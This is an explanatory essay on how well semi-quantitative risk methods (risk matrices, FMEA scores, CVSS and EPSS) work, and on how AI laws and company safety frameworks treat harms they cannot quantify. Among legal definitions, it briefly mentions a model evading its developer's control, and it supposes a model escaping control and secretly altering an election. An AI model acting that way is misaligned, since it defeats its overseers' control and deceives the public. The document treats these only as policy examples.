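Physical injury is worse than fraud however far apart the severity levels are, because it has as many cases that are at least moderate and more that are severe. It is worse than loss of privacy for a similar reason. But fraud and loss of privacy can't be ranked without knowing the spacing, since fraud has more cases that are at least moderate and loss of privacy has more severe ones. If a minor harm counts as 0 and a severe one as 1, fraud is worse overall only if a moderate harm counts as more than about 0.43. Any method that ranks the two therefore relies on an assumption about the value of a moderate harm, even if the assumption is unstated.

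Gaps in incident records can also distort a ranking of incidents. If hospitals reported every AI error and banks reported one in ten, medical harms could look more common than financial ones even if they were rarer.

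## How well have semi-quantitative methods worked?

A risk matrix can put two risks in the wrong order even if the assessor knows the likelihood and severity of both exactly, as Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, proved. Suppose that both scales run from 0 to 1 and that the matrix divides each into thirds, numbered 1 to 3. The assessor multiplies the two levels to get a score:

| | Likelihood | Severity | Matrix score | Expected loss |
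|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.35 (level 2) | 0.35 (level 2) | 4 | 0.12 |
| Risk B | 0.30 (level 1) | 0.65 (level 2) | 2 | 0.195 |

The matrix ranks A above B, although B's expected loss is about 60% larger. B's likelihood is just below the boundary between levels 1 and 2, which halves its score. Its severity is almost twice A's, but both get the same severity score because 0.35 and 0.65 are in the same third of the scale.

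Mistakes like this can be rare. If one risk could fall anywhere in A's square and another anywhere in B's, the matrix would rank them wrongly only about 2% of the time. But mistakes become much more common when the worst harms are also the least likely. Suppose a matrix divides each scale in half, and each harm's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. A harm with a severity of 0.4 has a likelihood of 0.35 and an expected loss of 0.14. The matrix rates it "low" because both values are in the lower half. A harm with a severity of 0.6 has a likelihood of 0.15 and an expected loss of only 0.09, but the matrix rates it "medium" because its severity is in the upper half. Every "medium" harm here has a smaller expected loss than every "low" one, so an assessor would do better by tossing a coin, and Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

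*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested whether a matrix would rate smaller risks above larger ones, using Canadian data on 12 infections that donated blood can carry. The matrix never did, even though the more dangerous infections were generally rarer. It did so only when the researchers added invented infections that roughly fitted the same pattern. This is a fairly weak test, because the researchers chose the severities by judgement and used them both to fill in the matrix and to calculate the "true" risks. Even so, the infections that the matrix rated "low" differed in calculated risk by a factor of 1,000.

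These errors still occur with tenfold bands. If risks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each band, two risks in neighbouring squares will be in the wrong order about once in 24 comparisons.

### Matrices in the oil industry

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel examined 30 oil and gas papers that recommended risk matrices as good practice. According to *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary in the trade magazine JPT, they found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. Most of the papers also coloured their matrices inconsistently. For example, some squares marked red, for unacceptable, represented smaller risks than squares marked yellow.

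The top severity category is a particular problem because it usually has no upper limit. In one example, every loss above $20 million gets the highest score. A $50 billion loss, about the size of BP's after the Macondo blowout in 2010, would score the same as a loss 2,500 times smaller.

The ranking can even depend on which way a company numbers its levels. In 25 of the 30 papers a higher number meant a worse risk, and in the other five a lower number did. Suppose one event has a likelihood of 5 and a severity of 1, and another has 3 for both, on scales where 5 is worst. Their products are 5 and 9, so the second event ranks as worse. If the company reverses the numbering so that 1 is worst, the first event's likelihood becomes 1 and its severity 5, while the second event's scores stay the same. The products are still 5 and 9, but a lower number is now worse, so the first event ranks as worse.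 Thomas and his co-authors also found that slightly changing the width of the categories could change the ranking.

### Do different people give the same scores?

These errors arise even when raters agree on the inputs, and raters often disagree. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis*, staff at two hospitals rated the same radiotherapy procedure. One person's highest risk priority number was 90 and another's was 420. A hospital that acted only on numbers above 100 would have taken no action based on the first person's ratings.

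Some of the disagreement comes from raters' different jobs. *Real-time gated proton therapy* reports less agreement when the raters came from two staff groups than when they came from one, and suggests that medical physicists and radiation therapists may understand the checks on a treatment differently.

Raters may agree better on broad levels than on exact scores. In the abstracts of the *2014 AAPM Spring Clinical Meeting* (2014), a medical physics conference, one team reported scoring 81 steps in a treatment and sorting them into high, intermediate and low risk. The team then reviewed the groups and recommended moving only ten steps to a different one. But the groups were based on the members' own average scores, and a second team might have sorted the steps quite differently.

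Clearer descriptions also help. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, an exercise across several institutions, physicists' scores varied partly because they understood the failures differently. After they met and rewrote each failure as a concrete scenario, their scores moved closer together. The results of the teams that analysed the ammonia plant also moved closer together when they agreed on pipe lengths.

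But people can agree on a score and still be wrong. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* compared hospital teams' scores for two antibiotics with the hospital's own incident reports and found no significant correlation. This may be partly because staff don't report every incident. But incomplete reporting is less likely to explain why the teams left missed doses off their lists, since staff reported those failures most often.

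### Do matrices help people compare risks?

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a matrix helps, in two randomised experiments with about 2,700 members of the British public. The matrix used the same likelihood levels as the National Risk Register, each five times the one below.

In the first experiment, some people saw flood risks on a standard matrix and others read the same information in a short paragraph. Both groups then answered 18 questions about comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more. The matrix group averaged 7.6 correct answers and the paragraph group 7.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

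Changing the labels helped much more. In the second experiment, half the participants saw levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The average score was 7.6 with the first set and 10.4 with the second. The researchers had told both groups that each level was five times the last, so the explanation alone was not enough. Even with the better labels, people got more than 40% of the questions wrong.

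Most of the participants had never used a risk matrix, and professionals might do better. But experience with numbers may not protect people from every error. A leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind these experiments, describes further studies in which people preferred measures that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people were the most likely to do this. A company could spend money moving a risk from just inside red to just inside yellow, even if the same money could have removed far more risk without changing any colours.

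### Predicting which software flaws attackers will use

None of these experiments shows whether the scores predict real events. Computer security offers a better test, because defenders score tens of thousands of software flaws a year and can later learn which ones attackers used. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the number of flaws recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 in November. The security company VulnCheck says attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, so a company that can't fix every flaw needs to know which to fix first.

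Many companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a software flaw's technical severity from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. Its developers trained it on records of past attacks and judge both systems by coverage, the share of exploited flaws that a rule selects, and efficiency, the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit.

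Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, from the company that maintains EPSS, compares two rules that have similar coverage:

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 51% | 75% | 6% |
| Use EPSS to reach about the same coverage | 6% | About 75% | 47% |

On these figures, EPSS would save a company about seven-eighths of the work. But the figures come from EPSS's developers, and they cover all published flaws, including old ones that attackers were already known to use. Predicting that attackers will use those is much easier than predicting whether they will use a new flaw.

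Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, ran a harder test. They reconstructed each new flaw's scores as of 30 days after publication and selected the top 5% under each scoring system. They then counted how many of the selected flaws a US government agency added to its list of known exploited flaws over the next 180 days. They excluded flaws already on the list.

| Flaws published | Selected by each system | Later listed as exploited | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS |
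|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 5 | 16 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

For 2025, EPSS had 40% coverage and CVSS had 12.5%. Random picks would have caught two of the 40 flaws on average, so both did better than chance. CVSS led in early 2026, but only by one flaw, which means very little. Efficiency was below 1% for both systems in both periods, and both missed more than half of the flaws that the agency later listed. Attackers also use flaws that never reach the list, so these figures understate how many selected flaws were worth fixing.

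CVSS lacked detail in the same way a risk matrix does. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws tied at a score of exactly 9.8 for 1,678 of the 1,919 places. Martinuz and Ceravolo broke the tie by choosing the flaws published first. Depending on which tied flaws were chosen, CVSS could have caught three to nine exploited flaws in 2025, still far fewer than EPSS. In early 2026 the range was one to five, so the tie-breaking rule decided which system caught more exploited flaws.

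The same flaw can also get a different score when the scoring system is updated. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) compares two versions of CVSS on the same 113 flaws. The average score was 6.4 under version 2 and 7.6 under version 3. A company that fixed every flaw scoring above 7 would probably have had more to fix after the update, although its software was no less secure.

EPSS has weaknesses of its own. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that 22% of the known exploited flaws it examined had no EPSS score until after the exploitation was known. EPSS also doesn't measure how much damage an attack would do, so a company still needs some measure of severity. Many users treat CVSS as a forecast, but as Empirical Security's *EPSS* acknowledges, the CVSS documentation clearly describes it as a measure of technical severity, not of the risk of exploitation. Blaming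 CVSS for poor forecasts is therefore a little unfair.

The main advantage of EPSS is that its developers can check its forecasts against what attackers did and improve it. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5, released in June 2026, scored 0.633 on a measure of ranking accuracy where a perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.025. Version 4, which Martinuz and Ceravolo tested, scored 0.514 on the same data. Developers could build similar forecasts for AI-assisted fraud or other harms with many recorded cases, but not for a loss of human control.

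### What readers think "very likely" means

Assessors who don't trust scores can use words instead, but people can use the same words to mean very different probabilities. Sutherland and colleagues mention that intelligence analysts have used "serious possibility" to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments, tries to prevent this by defining its terms. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "very unlikely" means below 10%. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested these definitions in 2009. They asked people to read sentences from the panel's reports and estimate the intended probabilities. The answers were generally too close to 50%, even when the readers had the panel's definitions in front of them. In 2014 Budescu and colleagues reported the same pattern in 24 countries.

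The error makes unlikely harms sound more likely and likely harms sound less so. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 25% when the author meant 5% will think the risk is five times as large. The experiments also found that it helped to put the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)". Companies that describe AI risks in words could do the same, although they would first have to decide what numbers they meant.

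### Testing experts on questions with known answers

Numerical estimates are useful only if the people who give them know how uncertain those numbers are. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to check this. Before experts estimate an unknown quantity, they answer similar questions whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Experts are well calibrated if their ranges contain the true value that often. On a test of ten questions, a well-calibrated expert would get about nine ranges right, and would get five or fewer right only about once in 600 tests.

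In *Expert Elicitation* (2018), Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that used this method, with 320 experts in all. For each expert, they calculated the probability that a well-calibrated person would do as badly. It was below 5% for 227 of the 320, whereas we would expect about 16 such results if all the experts had been well calibrated. They were answering questions about their own fields, so expertise in a subject does not guarantee a good sense of one's own uncertainty.

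Cooke's method then gives more weight to the experts who did well, and may give no weight to those who did badly. In most of the studies, the weighted answers also did better than a simple average on test questions that the analysts had held back. A panel on AI risk could use questions about next quarter's incident reports or the results of a forthcoming trial. Good answers would be some reason to trust an expert about fraud or cyberattacks next year, but much less reason to trust them about human extinction.

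### Natural disasters and terrorism

In 2010 the National Research Council, which had criticised the US Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism assessment two years earlier, reviewed the department's risk analysis as a whole in *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis*. The council judged the models of natural disasters to be close to the state of the art and suitable for the decisions they supported. But it did not find any of the department's other risk analysis good enough yet to support decisions, because nobody had tested whether the results were valid and reliable.

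Both groups of analysts worked for the same department, so the difference was mainly in the evidence. Analysts who model floods have long records of river levels, and they can compare predicted and actual damage after each flood. Terrorist attacks on any particular kind of target are too rare to provide such records or comparisons, and attackers respond to defences.

The department often assessed terrorism risk by multiplying scores for threat, vulnerability and consequences. The council accepted that all three matter but objected to multiplying them as if they were independent, because terrorists may choose a target for its weakness. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that one formula for distributing security grants gave every state and city the same vulnerability score, so the score had no effect on who got the money.

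The council also advised against putting terrorism and natural disasters into a single measure of risk. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* gives another reason for caution about rankings that use only words or levels. If one danger is thousands of times greater than another, a list that ranks them first and second leaves out the size of the difference, which is the most important fact about them.

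### Is the discussion worth more than the score?

Supporters of matrices often concede much of this but reply that the score isn't the main benefit. The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) says a matrix helps keep a workshop on track and encourages robust discussion, which can be more useful than the rating. Vatanpour and colleagues also favor keeping matrices, provided people use them to start a discussion about priorities rather than to make the decision.

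The radiotherapy exercise gives this view some support, since the physicists discovered when they compared their scores that they had understood the failures differently. A single person writing a report might never have noticed the ambiguity. But the hospital teams discussed antibiotics and still left out missed doses. Scoring how bad each item on a list is does little to show which items are missing.

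It is also unclear whether the discussion needs a matrix. The consultancy Process Improvement Institute, drawing on more than 11,000 safety reviews of industrial plants, says a risk matrix detracts from brainstorming and is unnecessary for at least 95% of an experienced team's judgements. That is one firm's opinion of its own work, not an experiment, but Talbot's view also rests on experience. A proper test would randomly assign teams to discuss the same system with or without scores, then compare the hazards they found with what later went wrong.

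Discussion also takes time. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff in children's hospital care proposed 19 topics over six months but completed only eight assessments. They abandoned seven of the others because the participants had no time.

The claim that scores record people's assumptions is weaker. Calculating a frequency requires a pipe length, so the ammonia teams could discover that they had assumed different ones. With a matrix, all the teams could have written "unlikely" and believed that they agreed. A matrix records assumptions only if somebody writes down the reasons for each rating, as the PRA for AI workbook asks assessors to do, and those notes would be just as useful without the score.

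## What do AI laws and company safety frameworks do about harms they cannot quantify?

Under the European Union's code of practice and the laws of California and New York, developers of the most advanced AI models choose their own limits, explain them and promise to keep to them. Neither the code nor the laws set an equivalent to the nuclear industry's benchmark of one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years.

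### The EU code of practice

The code is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its drafters assumed those duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires them to model each large-scale risk with methods that are at least "state of the art". The glossary defines that phrase as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond "best practice", which it defines as whatever developers of the models covered accept as best. Neither definition names a method. In 2026, Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what "state of the art" means for risk modelling.

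Developers must also estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but not necessarily in numbers. The code gives three examples of a suitable format: a word such as "moderate", a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high", or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. Like other verbal ratings, the first two can mean very different probabilities to different readers.

Developers decide whether to release a model based mainly on what it can do. For each of the main risks, they define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They may add risk estimates to the tiers but don't have to. They then explain why the risk is acceptable, allow a margin for error, and proceed only if they judge all the risks acceptable. The margin has to reflect, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been, but few AI risk assessments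 have a record that anyone could check.

The code has a clearer use for probabilities in forecasting progress. Developers estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far, and they may give this estimate as a probability distribution. People can check these forecasts within a few years, unlike estimates of the chance of a catastrophe.

To protect models from theft, the code specifies an attacker that developers must be able to keep out, much like a nuclear plant's design basis threat. The attacker is a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Developers must also guard against insiders.

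The code also lets a developer skip outside testing for a new model if the model scores no higher than an older "safe reference model" on relevant tests and there is no other reason to think it more dangerous. A model that was on sale before the code came out can serve as the reference without a full assessment if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The developer then doesn't need an absolute estimate of the new model's risk, but how reassuring the comparison is depends on the older model's record.

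### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) adds that the model must have done at least one of these things:

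- given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition quantifies severity but describes likelihood only in words, so one developer could consider a 1 in 1,000 chance "material" while another ignored anything below 1 in 20.

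The severity thresholds also have odd effects. An incident that seriously injures 51 people is large enough to count, but one that kills 50 people and destroys $900 million of property is not. A thousand separate thefts of $5 million each would cost $5 billion in total, but none would reach the $1 billion threshold. The law's wording on cyberattacks seems not to cover attacks in which criminals closely supervise the AI system, so it may leave out many of the attacks in SaferAI's nine models, in which AI helps human criminals.

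The law sets a simple baseline by excluding risks from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, so a developer is responsible only for the risk its model adds.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release new models, but neither the framework nor the summaries have to include probabilities.

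New York originally had a different test. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages, and barred developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. The governor signed a replacement for that version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

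The new text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's definition and drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In November 2026, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

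The phrase "unreasonable risk" would have let a court decide that a release was too dangerous, although it is not a number either. Under the new version, the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise little. Another bill, published by the New York State Senate, would require the state to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk".

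Illinois enacted a similar law on 6 July 2026 and was the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audit requirement begins in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Auditors will check whether a developer has complied with the law, including whether it ran the tests it promised, but this won't establish whether the developer set its thresholds in the right place.

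*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A number written into law in 2025 might already be outdated. But a published risk assessment includes the developer's estimate of the risk only if the developer made one.

### Capability thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could base the thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors, and they have mostly chosen capabilities. A company describes a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If a model has the ability, the company adds safeguards such as tighter security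 or filters on what the model will answer.

Judging a model by its abilities is attractive because a company can test them before release, whereas nobody can measure how many people want to start an epidemic. But Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. Risk also depends on who can use the model, what they want and what obstacles they face. For example, the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected strong safeguards to remove most of the added risk of an epidemic, even if the AI's abilities stayed the same.

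A capability threshold also involves an unstated judgement about how much risk is acceptable. If a company adds safeguards only when a model solves half the tasks in a hacking test, it accepts the risk from a model that solves 49%, perhaps without ever having asked how large that risk is.

### Proposals for numerical risk thresholds

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that developers should make this judgement explicit. A risk threshold limits the likelihood of a given amount of harm. They thought risk estimates were still too unreliable for companies to base each release decision directly on them, so they recommended that companies use a risk threshold to set their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

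A simplified version of Righetti's model of biological attacks shows how this could work. Suppose that there are 20 million science and engineering graduates and that 1% of them could already make a dangerous virus. Each year one capable person in 20 million tries to start an epidemic, and one attempt in five succeeds. If society will accept an added risk of at most one epidemic in 1,000 years, AI may enable no more than 100,000 extra graduates to make the virus:

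100,000 × (1 / 20,000,000) × (1 / 5) = 0.001 per year

The capability threshold is therefore a success rate of 1.5% among the graduates, up from 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that small, a trial would need about 7,700 people in each group. If society would accept only one added epidemic in 10,000 years, the capability threshold would be 1.05%, and the trial would need more than 600,000 people in each group. A strict risk threshold can require a capability threshold that nobody can test. The company would then have to rely on easier measurements, such as scores on written questions, and guess how they relate to success in a laboratory.

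Raman and colleagues point out that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear answer. Under a limit of 2% a year, a model would pass on Righetti's central estimate for the future with AI but fail on the upper end of the interval (0.15% to 13%). A regulator would have to specify which figure counts, as the NRC staff propose to do for rare reactor events.

Raman and colleagues still favour setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now, with wide safety margins. They want these thresholds to combine numbers with qualitative judgement and to lean towards caution where data are scarce. They also recommend comparing a model with an appropriate base case, so that words such as "minimal" and "substantial" describe an increase over that base case.

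Even a perfect estimate wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Suppose everyone agreed that a model added a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an epidemic that would kill a million people, an average of 100 deaths a year, and that it also sped up medical research enough to save 1,000 lives a year. Some people would release it because it would save more lives on average than it would take. Others would object that the people at risk never agreed to it, or that the company would keep the profits while the public bore the danger. These are political disagreements, which experts in biology or AI have no special authority to resolve.

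This is a good objection to letting companies choose the number alone. Koessler and her colleagues considered regulators the most appropriate choice to set risk thresholds, and Raman and colleagues recommend deliberation among many affected groups. The objection is weaker against having a number at all, because setting a capability threshold involves the same political choice and makes it harder to see.

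### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. To argue that a model will not help anyone start an epidemic, a developer might claim that the model cannot supply the knowledge a novice would need and that its safeguards would block dangerous requests anyway. Evidence could come from laboratory trials for the first claim and from attempts to get past the safeguards for the second.

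OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety cases as evidence-based arguments. The company requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. The EU code doesn't use the term "safety case", but it similarly requires developers to justify in detail why a model's risks are acceptable and to describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold.

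A developer could put a probability into the evidence, such as an upper bound on how often the safeguards fail. The main claim could also be a probability, for example that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below one in a million. But the developer would then have to consider the chance that the argument itself is wrong. Suppose reviewers are 99% confident in the argument, and that if it is wrong, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100. The overall chance is

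0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000, a hundred times the figure in the claim. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. A developer who lowered the claimed figure to one in a billion would hardly change the total, but one who found and fixed a flaw in the argument might change it a great deal.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which resembles a safety case, states its main conclusions in words rather than as a probability. METR's reviewers could still say which steps of the argument persuaded them. A single probability would not have shown them where they disagreed with Anthropic.

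### Does risk regulation favour harms that are easy to measure?

In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the legal scholar Kaminski argues that treating AI harms as risks is itself a policy choice. Risk regulation usually assumes that people will use a technology and tries to fix its faults, so it tends to neglect whether they should use it at all. It works best for harms that are easy to quantify, and it can make political decisions look technical. It rarely compensates the people who get hurt. Kaminski warns that the harms it overlooks often fall on marginalised groups.

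Some risk regulation does not depend on numbers. Kaminski distinguishes the heavily quantitative American approach of the 1960s to 1980s from three others: environmental reviews that support democratic oversight, a British approach that directs regulators' effort towards the largest risks, and standards that help organisations manage their own risks. Company safety frameworks most resemble the last.

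We can test part of the argument by checking which harms the newer rules and frameworks cover. The table leaves out car crashes and medical device failures because they mostly come under separate safety rules.

| | AI-assisted attacks | Loss of control | Gradual harms | Rights and fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Always | Always | Large-scale manipulation always, others sometimes | Sometimes |
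| California and New York | Weapons, and cyberattacks without human oversight | Yes | No | No |
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks in 2024 | Yes | Yes, as "autonomy" | Persuasion, in some | No |
| Raman and colleagues' proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes, including economic disruption | Yes, including discrimination |

"Sometimes" means that developers must consider harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to public mental health when they list possible risks. They must assess such a harm in full only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities and large in scale, so a bias that older models share might not qualify.

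The table seems to support Kaminski. Researchers have made similar choices. The first draft of Raman and colleagues' proposal, in November 2024, covered only malicious uses that depended on a model's capabilities. They added wider social harms after criticism at their workshops. Jackson and colleagues' study of risk modelling excludes job losses and algorithmic bias.

But loss of control, one of the hardest harms to quantify, appears in every row. Discrimination is missing from two rows, although anyone with a company's records can calculate how often it interviews men and women. So the pattern can't be explained by how hard it is to estimate a probability. A better explanation is that these rules and frameworks are about sudden catastrophes, and that developers can test for the capabilities that might cause one. Discrimination depends more on how an employer or a lender uses a model, and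 other laws already prohibit much of it.

Kaminski's argument fits the definition of severity better. California and New York count only deaths, serious injuries and property losses. If a model escaped its developer's control and secretly altered the result of an election, these laws would not treat that as a catastrophe unless people were also hurt or lost property. New York's law specifies that a fall in the value of shares is not a property loss.

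### Bans, duties and compensation

The law can protect people from a harm without anyone estimating its probability, as some of the EU's bans do. To enforce the ban on emotion recognition at work, an inspector only has to show that an employer used such software for a prohibited purpose, not how many workers it harmed.

AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024) criticises these bans because they apply regardless of what a cost-benefit assessment would show. Supporters could reply that the bans are meant to work this way, so that a company can't escape one by producing a favourable estimate. The criticism is stronger for technologies with many uses. Lawmakers can describe emotion recognition at work precisely enough to ban it, but a ban on chatbots that give bad advice would cover every chatbot. When a catastrophe is possible but its probability is unknown,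 AEI proposes that governments intervene once "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. That rule doesn't require a probability, but people who disagree about the danger will disagree about when to stop waiting.

Regulators can enforce some duties without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and California generally allows 15 days. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The incident reports may eventually help analysts estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe.

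A court deciding on compensation considers a harm that has already happened. If a lender's AI system unlawfully refuses someone a loan, that person's claim is equally good whether the system makes such mistakes once in 100 decisions or once in a million. Kaminski values lawsuits partly because they give companies feedback about what went wrong. New York's law does not let injured people sue over violations of it, but they keep their rights under other laws.

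Lawsuits are less useful for the largest harms and the most gradual ones. A company with $50 billion can lose no more than that, even if it causes $5 trillion of damage, so the threat of paying compensation gives it too little reason to prevent such a large disaster. Victims of gradual harms may be unable to prove that a product harmed them. The increase in risk is often too small, as with AI and loneliness, for statistics alone to show that the product probably harmed a particular person.

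Reporting duties have a similar gap. Under the EU code, developers must report serious harm to a person's mental health, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, within 15 days of learning that their model was involved. A developer could have to report a suicide that followed months of conversations with a chatbot, but probably would not have to report that a million users had each become slightly lonelier.
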